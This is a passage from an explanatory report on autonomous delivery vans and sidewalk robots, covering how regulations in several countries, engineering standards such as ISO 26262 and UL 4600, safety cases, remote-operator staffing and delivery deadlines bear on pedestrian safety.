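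Another clause requires a vehicle traveling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a visible pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If people cross faster and a collision becomes unavoidable, the vehicle may switch from avoiding the crash to reducing its severity, but only if the manufacturer can show that doing so makes people safer. A manufacturer couldn't use that clause to justify braking gently for a smoother ride.

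Regulators can demand much more of a vehicle at low speed, as the rules for valet parking show. A vehicle doing valet parking may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anyone who crosses or stands in its path. The tests include people who come out from behind an obstruction. A van reversing at a loading dock meets similar dangers. The general regulation requires the van to drive as well in reverse as it does forwards, but applies its weaker collision rules.

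### Whose life counts, and what happens after a crash

When every option puts someone's life at risk, the EU regulation forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". That rule would exclude a planner that ranked people by age, as in Evans and colleagues' example. The regulation also forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants, though this adds little for a van with no occupants.

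Software can still treat children differently for other reasons. Slowing down near a school because children are more likely to run out is a response to predicted behaviour and doesn't rank one life above another. The regulation even encourages makers to take account of how vulnerable road users are. If the same impact would hurt an older person more than a younger one, a planner that counted the extra harm would tend to steer towards the younger person. It's unclear whether that counts as respecting vulnerability or as weighting people by age. The Munich planner's harm formula leaves out age, which avoids the question.

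After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. Cruise's taxi in San Francisco arguably did something similar when it pulled over with a woman beneath it. Under the regulation, a vehicle can't resume normal operation until self-checks, an operator, or both confirm that it is in a safe state. But a self-check of the brakes and sensors might not reveal a person underneath, and the clause doesn't expressly require anyone to look.

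The regulation also doesn't cover scheduling, which creates much of the pressure to hurry. Its definition of the driving task excludes "trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints", which the dispatch system handles. The performance rules therefore limit how a van responds to a tight schedule without limiting the schedule itself.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany's rules came first, taking effect in 2021. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to have a system for avoiding accidents. If harm is unavoidable, the system must account for the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. This strict ranking puts a pedestrian's life above the van and its parcels. Like the EU regulation, Section 1e forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics, as Germany's ethics commission recommended in 2017.

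Under the same section, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It can then suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. If a broken-down truck blocks a lane beside a solid line, a van in Germany therefore has to stop and get approval before overtaking, whereas Halder and colleagues' planner would overtake by itself, as in their main example.

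This requirement lengthens the delay, and a stationary van may force pedestrians or cyclists to go around it. But it also prevents a company from quietly programming its vans to break minor rules whenever this saves time, as Tesla's software did at stop signs.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more flexible. A vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally, but it counts as safe if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and as legal if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. The government must define what is acceptable partly through a statement of safety principles. In writing them, it must aim to ensure that driverless vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

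The aim of safer roads overall concerns total harm, so it is compatible with a single score. The comparison with careful drivers can protect a particular pedestrian if the principles address behaviour on each kind of street. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027. Until the government settles the principles, the Act doesn't specify how slowly a maker's van must pass a row of parked cars.

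### The United States

No US federal rule governs how a driverless vehicle should behave around pedestrians. The law firm Sidley notes that US vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, so the UN's "competent and careful driver" standard would fit poorly among them. The firm thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text as regulation, though the text may influence what US officials expect from manufacturers.

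In July 2026 NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance instead, and is taking comments until July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the possible chapters include driving competence, behaviour after a crash and encounters with emergency crews. These topics cover most of the failures described earlier, but companies could ignore the guidance. A bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced in February would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

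Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, is the closest thing to a federal rule on the conflict between completing a delivery and protecting pedestrians. It requires new cars and vans with a gross weight of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) to brake automatically for other vehicles and for pedestrians, including in the dark. Very slow vans such as Nuro's R2X belong to a separate legal class and appear to be exempt. NHTSA set a deadline of September 2029 but proposed in November 2026 to delay it by two years.

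The standard also limits unnecessary braking. In two tests the vehicle travels at 80 km/h, once over a steel plate in the road and once between two parked cars. Nobody is in the way, and the emergency system may add no more than 0.25 g of braking, or about 2.5 m/s². These tests address the false alarms that worried Uber better than a one-second delay would. The same vehicle must also pass the pedestrian tests, so a maker can't reduce false alarms simply by making the system slow to respond to people.

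These tests cover only emergencies. A van could pass all of them whether it normally drives past parked cars at 45 km/h or at 20 km/h. State traffic law governs that speed. California's vehicle code, for example, forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions, or at a speed that endangers people, even below the posted limit. It also forbids driving so slowly that the vehicle blocks normal traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safety.

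California's wording comes close to ranking safety strictly above speed, since drivers may go slowly for safety but may never endanger people. But legislators wrote it for human drivers, whom police and courts judge one case at a time. A fleet's vehicles must balance speed against safety on thousands of streets a day, usually without an officer nearby, and driving slightly too fast beside parked cars rarely leads to a ticket. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can send the company a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. These notices work for running a red light, but less well for a speed that is legal and only slightly imprudent.

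### China

China, which has most of the world's delivery vans, supported the UN texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its representative told the UN working party in January that the corresponding Chinese rule is based on the draft of No. 26 but adds provisions and more detail. The added detail could help pedestrians if it includes figures for pedestrians' speed or for people hidden from view. The UN draft leaves those figures to manufacturers.

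Chinese traffic law requires the driver of a motor vehicle to slow down at a crosswalk and stop if someone is crossing. This rule applies less clearly to small delivery vans, because cities have been able to choose how to classify them. In 2021 Beijing's test zone for driverless vehicles decided to manage them like non-motor vehicles, the category that includes bicycles. A van travelling slowly in a cycle lane poses little danger to people on the road, but it comes closer to pedestrians and cyclists. The classification makes much less sense for a loaded Z10 at 55 km/h.

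Approved corridors and live monitoring give Shenzhen another way to balance deliveries against pedestrian safety. Officials can keep vans off a street at school closing time without knowing the weights or rankings in the vans' software. This method is blunt, but it controls routes and hours, which the European performance rules leave to the company.

### Robots that count as pedestrians

Many US states treat a sidewalk robot roughly as a pedestrian. Florida's 2017 law gives a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk a pedestrian's rights and duties, but also requires it to yield to people on foot and not interfere with them unreasonably. The duty to yield applies even when a delivery is late, as it would under a strict ranking of safety over delivery. The ban on unreasonable interference should keep a robot from yielding by stopping in the middle of a narrow sidewalk.

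Legislators haven't made clear what yielding means when pedestrians move out of the vehicle's way first. Many of the pedestrians Gehrke and colleagues filmed made room for Starship's robots. Some may have done so out of politeness and others because they had no choice. A court could treat the two differently, but an operator's records would probably show both as encounters without a collision.

Where the law counts robots as pedestrians, drivers may also have to stop for them at crosswalks. That protects the delivery, but it might cause the kind of hard braking that hurt bus passengers in Tallinn.

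Weight and speed limits vary widely. Washington's 2019 law allows robots weighing up to 120 pounds (54 kg) without cargo, at up to 6 mph. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows up to 550 pounds (249 kg) without cargo, at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas and 25 mph on roads. The table uses the Munich formula to estimate how much a collision with an empty robot at each limit would change the speed of a stationary 75 kg person.

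| Robot | Weight | Speed | Change in the person's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship's model in Milton Keynes | 35 kg | 6 km/h | 2 km/h |
| At Washington's limits | 54 kg | 10 km/h | 4 km/h |
| At Pennsylvania's limits for pedestrian areas | 249 kg | 19 km/h | 15 km/h |

The robot at Pennsylvania's limits would also need about five metres to stop, if it reacted and braked as well as the van in the earlier examples. A duty to yield gives much less protection to somebody who steps out of a shop doorway two metres ahead. For robots this heavy, the speed limit protects pedestrians more than the duty to yield does.

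Some cities have gone further than the states. In 2017 San Francisco allowed robots only for testing under permit, with a top speed of 3 mph and no more than nine in the city. Toronto banned them from sidewalks and cycle tracks in 2021, after disabled residents and others objected to having to get around them. Several US states have restricted their cities' power to ban robots, so cities there may have to rely on speed limits or agreements with operators to protect crowded sidewalks.

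## How makers must show that delivery targets do not weaken safety

Speed limits and duties to yield apply once a vehicle is on the street. By then, the company has already decided how heavily its planner penalizes delay, how many vans each remote operator oversees, and how late a delivery can be before someone has to explain it. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that a company's incentives largely determine how safe its vehicles are. If he is right, a city needs to know who can stop a software release as much as it needs to know the planner's weights.

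### Incentives inside the company

In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor who has to decide whether a robotaxi is ready for public roads. The assessor's boss, the head of engineering, gets a large bonus if the launch is on time and threatens to fire anyone who holds it up. Everyone above the boss is in a similar position, including the chief executive, who needs the launch to secure the next round of funding. No one in this chain would gain by delaying the launch, even though none of them wants a dangerous vehicle. The case is deliberately extreme, but Koopman thinks a small part of this pressure would usually be enough to bias the assessor.

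Some of the pressure comes from investors. According to *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022), venture capital can commit a company to a five-year timeline, which encourages visible progress such as removing the safety driver. Founders who plan to sell the company may also leave the cost of safety to the buyer. Similar pressures can affect staffing. According to BTW Media, about five months before the Tempe crash, Uber gave one test operator the work of two, although its software relied on that person to brake in an emergency.

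Commercial incentives can also favour safety. A company that wants to be in business in ten years has good reason to avoid serious crashes. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Waymo also has investors and competitors, yet its cars injure few pedestrians. Commercial pressure is therefore a reason to check a company's decisions, but it doesn't prove that they are bad.

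Koopman wants companies to meet a fixed set of minimum requirements whatever the cost, after which they can reasonably trade further safety against profit. In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, he points out that few people would pay $1,000 for a robotaxi ride that was marginally safer than a $20 ride with a human driver. His minimum requirements resemble the Munich planner's cap on risk, but apply to the whole company.

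*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by Koopman and Widen, adds that the requirements should cover who bears the risk as well as how much risk there is in total. With a separate limit for pedestrians, a van company couldn't justify injuring more pedestrians on the grounds that drivers no longer get hurt.

### What the standards cover

Engineering standards set out how a company should look for hazards and what it should document. Each of the seven in this table is voluntary unless a law or contract requires a company to follow it.

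| Standard and year | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | Harm from a system that works as designed |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| UL 4600 (2023) | The safety case for an autonomous product | Which design to use and what counts as a pass |
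| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design, testing and monitoring of driving systems in road vehicles | Systems that existed before it came out |
| ISO 39003 (2023) | Ethical questions to consider when designing self-driving vehicles | What the vehicle should do when people's interests conflict |
| ISO 4448 (first part 2024) | Robots in public areas, including sidewalks | Tests of how a robot treats pedestrians, since the first part is only an overview |
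| UL 3300 (2024) | Fire, electrical and movement hazards of service robots | How much delay a robot should accept for a pedestrian's sake |

ISO/TS 5083 covers trucks as well as cars but exempts any driving system that was already in operation or under development when the document came out, according to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body. Most autonomous delivery vans now on the road could therefore be exempt. Since the document only offers guidance, the exemption matters mainly if a customer or regulator asks a maker to follow ISO/TS 5083.

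Of the standards here, UL 4600 comes closest to dealing with commercial pressure. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, note that it requires an assurance case (another name for a safety case) for the system's whole life. It also has rules about who may assess that case. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but the other standards do less to keep assessors independent of the people who want to launch.

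### A van that dismisses a real pedestrian

Suppose a van is travelling at 45 km/h when its sensors pick up something that might be a person. The software treats it as a likely false alarm and holds back the brakes, and the van hits a pedestrian. Under ISO 26262, engineers would rate this hazard in three ways:

- **Severity** runs from S0 to S3. The impact could kill, so the rating is S3.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in the situation. A delivery van passes people on nearly every trip, so the rating is E4.
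- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether the driver or anyone else could prevent the harm. There is no driver, a remote operator would react too late, and few pedestrians could jump clear, so the rating is C3.

If none of the three ratings is zero, their sum sets the level of care the engineers must take. A total of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest level, which applies to this hazard.

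However, the engineers have some freedom in how they describe the situation. If they define it as "a person steps out within the van's stopping distance" instead of "the van passes people", exposure might fall to E2 and the hazard to level B. If they also assume that nine in ten pedestrians would get out of the way, the hazard falls to level A. A lower level allows less demanding work and a less independent assessor, so a company in a hurry has a reason to prefer the narrower description. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes measuring how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's movements, which would provide at least some evidence for the controllability rating.

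Even level D doesn't address the main problem, which is that a van can fail to brake for a pedestrian when every component is working as designed. One of level D's targets is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. The fleet of 30,000 vans in the earlier examples operates for about 15 million hours a year, so it would have at most one such failure about every seven years. But if each van met a real emergency with a pedestrian once every 10,000 hours, and the false-alarm filter wrongly dismissed 1% of them, the fleet would fail to brake for about 15 people a year.

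ISO 21448 fits this hazard better because it covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger the error, such as low sun, a person pushing a bicycle or a child half hidden by a car. They then change the design, perhaps by braking gently while the software checks, and test it in the known conditions and in others that might reveal new problems. ISO 26262 still applies if a programming mistake makes the filter delay braking longer than its designers intended.

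The company still has to choose how sure the software must be before it brakes. In the earlier example with traffic behind, an empty van should brake hard if the chance that a person is there exceeds about 1 in 2,600. A company that cared mainly about smooth, punctual trips might wait until the chance was 1 in 10. A company could describe either threshold as protection against false alarms, and ISO 21448 doesn't give a number that would rule either one out.

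### The safety case and its weakest point

A safety case for the filter needs a claim that somebody could prove wrong. The company might claim that on its approved streets, at up to 45 km/h, the filter holds back necessary braking in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies with a pedestrian. If the fleet has 1,500 such emergencies a year, that still allows one or two failures a year, and the company would have to argue separately that this was acceptable.

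To support the claim with 95% confidence, the company needs about 3,000 emergencies without a failure. The fleet would take two years to encounter that many, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation and track tests with dummies. The company then has to show that the simulations and track tests resemble real streets, including the bad light and cluttered kerbs that cause false alarms. It also has to repeat the work whenever engineers change the filter, because the safety case would otherwise describe software the vans no longer use.

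The strongest objection is that a van's logs would record a wrongly dismissed person as a false alarm. The filter could then appear to have a perfect record no matter how many people it had ignored. The logs also omit near misses with people the van never detected.

To answer this, the company could have reviewers watch the raw camera footage from a random sample of dismissed alarms without telling them how the software classified them. Suppose the fleet's software dismisses a million alarms a year, and in a sample of 10,000 the reviewers find two people the van should have braked for. The best estimate for the whole fleet is then 200 such cases a year. With only two cases in the sample, the true number could be from about 24 to 720, but even 24 would disprove the claim.

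Those reviewers need to be free to report bad news. ISO 26262's highest level of independence requires a reviewer from outside the department that did the work. Koopman points out that this person may still hold stock options that become worthless if the launch fails. UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, to have taken no part in the development, and to have managers sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence. A consultancy that both helps a company prepare for an assessment and carries it out is checking its own work.

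An independent assessment is of little use if managers can ignore the result. Koopman suggests asking whether a negative assessment stops the release. If it does, managers who want to launch on time have a reason to fix the filter early.

### What the 2026 UN rules add

The new UN texts would turn some of this voluntary practice into law in countries that apply them. Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum that the texts rely more on a safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). A safety management system is a company's procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and making sure they are dealt with.

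According to Sidley's analysis of the draft, the safety management system must cover development, production and the vehicle's time in service, with periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company. Makers must also investigate and report dangerous events, and vehicles must store data about them. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests if the evidence isn't convincing. A 2022 EU regulation had already required makers of fully automated vehicles to have a safety management system.

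Under the draft guidance, auditors would check that a company's written safety policy sets out its principles, recognises the risks of its work, and explains who is responsible for safety and how the company involves its staff, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The executive accountable for safety would have to approve the policy, which would make it harder for senior managers to claim later that they knew nothing.

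Some proposed edits would weaken the guidance. One drops the word "effective" from "effective communication channels". Another refers to the existence of training plans instead of saying that staff should develop competence through structured training. The stated purpose is to streamline the text, and the binding rules may still require more. But an auditor following the new wording could confirm that engineers have a form for reporting dangerous settings without checking whether anyone reads the reports.

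The listed contents of the safety policy don't include delivery targets either. An auditor could treat a punctuality target as one of the risks of the company's work, but it is the manufacturer that must run the management system. The target may come from a courier company that bought the vans and has no such duty.

In the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles, Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless an independent party assesses them. The group also asked for crash reports to include the distance driven and whether a remote operator was involved. Researchers could then start to compare companies that staff their control rooms differently.

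### From the contract to the street

A delivery deadline can enter the planner's cost calculation directly. Suppose a van has 100 parcels due by noon, and the contract charges the operator $2 for each late one. Just before noon, another four seconds of delay might raise the chance of missing the deadline by one percentage point. That adds an expected cost of $2, compared with 3.3 cents for four seconds in the earlier example. A planner that counted the penalty would slow beside parked cars only if the chance of somebody stepping out exceeded 1 in 290,000. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 1 in 17 million.

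The simplest safeguard is to keep the deadline out of the planner. The dispatch system can handle delays by changing the route or telling customers their parcels will be late. Targets can still affect the planner through the engineers who adjust it. If managers review late deliveries every week and near misses every quarter, those engineers will hear far more often that vans waited too long than that they moved too soon.

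Staffing is a less obvious route. Suppose each van asks a remote operator for help once every two hours, and the operator needs three minutes on average to deal with a request. If u is the share of the operator's time that requests take up, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait = 3 minutes × u / (1 − u)

The last column assumes that it costs CNY8,000 a month to keep one operator on duty. All these inputs are invented.

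| Vans per operator | Share of the operator's time in use | Average wait for help | Operator cost per van each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1 minute | CNY800 |
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes | CNY400 |
| 30 | 75% | 9 minutes | CNY267 |
| 36 | 90% | 27 minutes | CNY222 |

The formula somewhat overstates the longest waits, because a van already waiting doesn't send another request, but the pattern is realistic. Going from 10 vans to 20 saves a lot of money and adds two minutes to the wait, while going from 30 to 36 saves very little and triples the wait. A van that waits nine minutes for help may be blocking a sidewalk or an ambulance. The operator will also feel pressure to answer quickly, and the company will want the software to request help less often. In Austin, a wrong answer from a remote employee sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus, although nothing suggests the employee was overworked.

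Low prices make these savings more tempting. Yicai Global's *Price War Endangers Earnings at China's Driverless Delivery Vehicle Makers* (30 November 2026) reported that running a driverless delivery vehicle costs CNY2,000 to 2,500 ($300 to $375) a month, while several platforms were quoting tender prices below CNY2,000. At a cost of CNY2,250 and a price of CNY1,900, a company loses CNY350 a month on each van. In the table, raising the number of vans per operator from 10 to 20 saves CNY400, which would turn that loss into a profit of CNY50.

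The report contains no evidence that any company has cut safety to meet these prices. The cost estimate comes from Lian Chaochun, a manager at SAIC Maxus, a vehicle maker that has just entered the market and would presumably like prices to rise. He also described a safer way to cover costs, using the same van for one company's parcels by day and another's at night. That spreads the cost over more deliveries without changing how the van drives, but it would leave less time for maintenance, and a late finish on the first job would delay the second.

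### What hurried couriers can and can't show

Human couriers have worked under this kind of time pressure for years. In Xi'an, China, platforms typically allowed 30 to 40 minutes for an order, including the wait at the restaurant, according to *Reducing traffic violations in the online food delivery industry*. That left riders 20 to 30 minutes on the road, and sometimes less.

Couriers who feel rushed report more accidents. *Delivery workers' subordinate work in delivery platform companies and street accidents* (Siqueira, Werneck and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 online survey of 563 Brazilian delivery workers, most of them motorcyclists. Of those who often worked at a fast pace, 48.8% reported an accident at work in the past year, compared with 33.7% of the others. Most of the accidents were traffic accidents.

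The difference is less certain after adjustment for age, hours and several other factors. Accidents serious enough to need time off were then 36% more common among the rushed workers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16% fewer to 121% more. The adjustment seems to have included running red lights, which would hide some of the real effect if hurrying causes accidents partly by making riders run them. The volunteers who answered the survey may also differ from other couriers.

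In *Traffic crash risk among on-demand food delivery riders in Danang city, Vietnam*, Mai, Nguyen-Phuoc and colleagues (2025) looked at an earlier step in this sequence. Among 419 riders, job demands, including time pressure, helped to predict who intended to break traffic rules. But a one-time survey can't show whether the demands or the intention came first. Riders who enjoy taking risks may accept more orders and so feel more rushed. In *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 sources and found that most of the research has this weakness and relies on riders' own reports.

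*Algorithm-Driven Delivery and Urban Traffic Externalities* (2026), a better-designed study, compared Chinese cities that the country's dominant delivery platform entered at different times. It found that traffic accidents rose significantly after the platform arrived, and attributed the rise to rigid delivery times that push couriers to take risks. But a new platform also puts more riders on the road, which would increase accidents even if nobody hurried.

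These studies give good reason to suspect that tight deadlines make human couriers less safe, but they can't show how much a deadline affects a driverless van. A courier may run a red light to avoid losing money, but a van doesn't earn wages. Couriers also get tired, and software doesn't. *Occupational Fatigue and Multidimensional Traffic Risk Outcomes Among Motorcycle-Based Food Delivery Workers* (Kim, Park and Shim, 2026) found that among 336 South Korean couriers, those who were more tired reported more near misses. The surveys also mostly count injuries to riders rather than pedestrians.

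A deadline can make a van less careful only if somebody has connected the two, either in the software or in the way the company rewards its staff. That could be worse than a courier who rushes, because one changed setting affects every van at once, whereas couriers decide for themselves at each light. The software's response to deadlines is also easier to check, since an auditor can compare two versions of the software but can't inspect a courier's motives.

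*Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries* uses an economic model to compare penalising meal-delivery platforms with penalising their drivers. In the model, penalising the platform discourages it from promising unrealistic delivery times. Penalising drivers works less reliably, because the platform can offset the penalty with higher commissions that encourage speeding. For delivery vans, this suggests that regulators should also penalise the company that sets the deadline, which may be neither the van's maker nor its operator.

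In August 2026 three Chinese platforms said they would stop counting time at red lights against riders. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) reports that Meituan's app now uses live traffic-light data and the rider's location to extend the deadline by the length of the wait. No crash results were available when the trials began. Meituan also runs driverless delivery vehicles, and it could likewise exclude the time they spend waiting for pedestrians from their punctuality figures. Its managers would then have less reason to ask engineers for shorter waits.

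### What makers say in reply

Makers say they already protect safety decisions from commercial pressure. Kodiak AI, which develops driverless trucks, holds regular safety meetings of engineers, operations staff and managers, where it says the safety of the system comes before "deadlines or metrics". If the group can't justify the risk of an activity on the road, the company stops it. *Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations* (2026) recommends combining UL 4600 with safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in a company's safety case may no longer be true. The paper also favours a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment.

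These practices are sensible and may well help a company resist pressure. But the account comes from Kodiak itself, and an outsider can't tell from it how often the people at the meeting have overruled a deadline. Koopman's question about vetoes applies here too. A company could answer it by publishing how many releases its safety staff had delayed in the past year, and for how long. If they had delayed none, the engineers might have fixed every problem in time, but an auditor should then ask to see a problem that they fixed.
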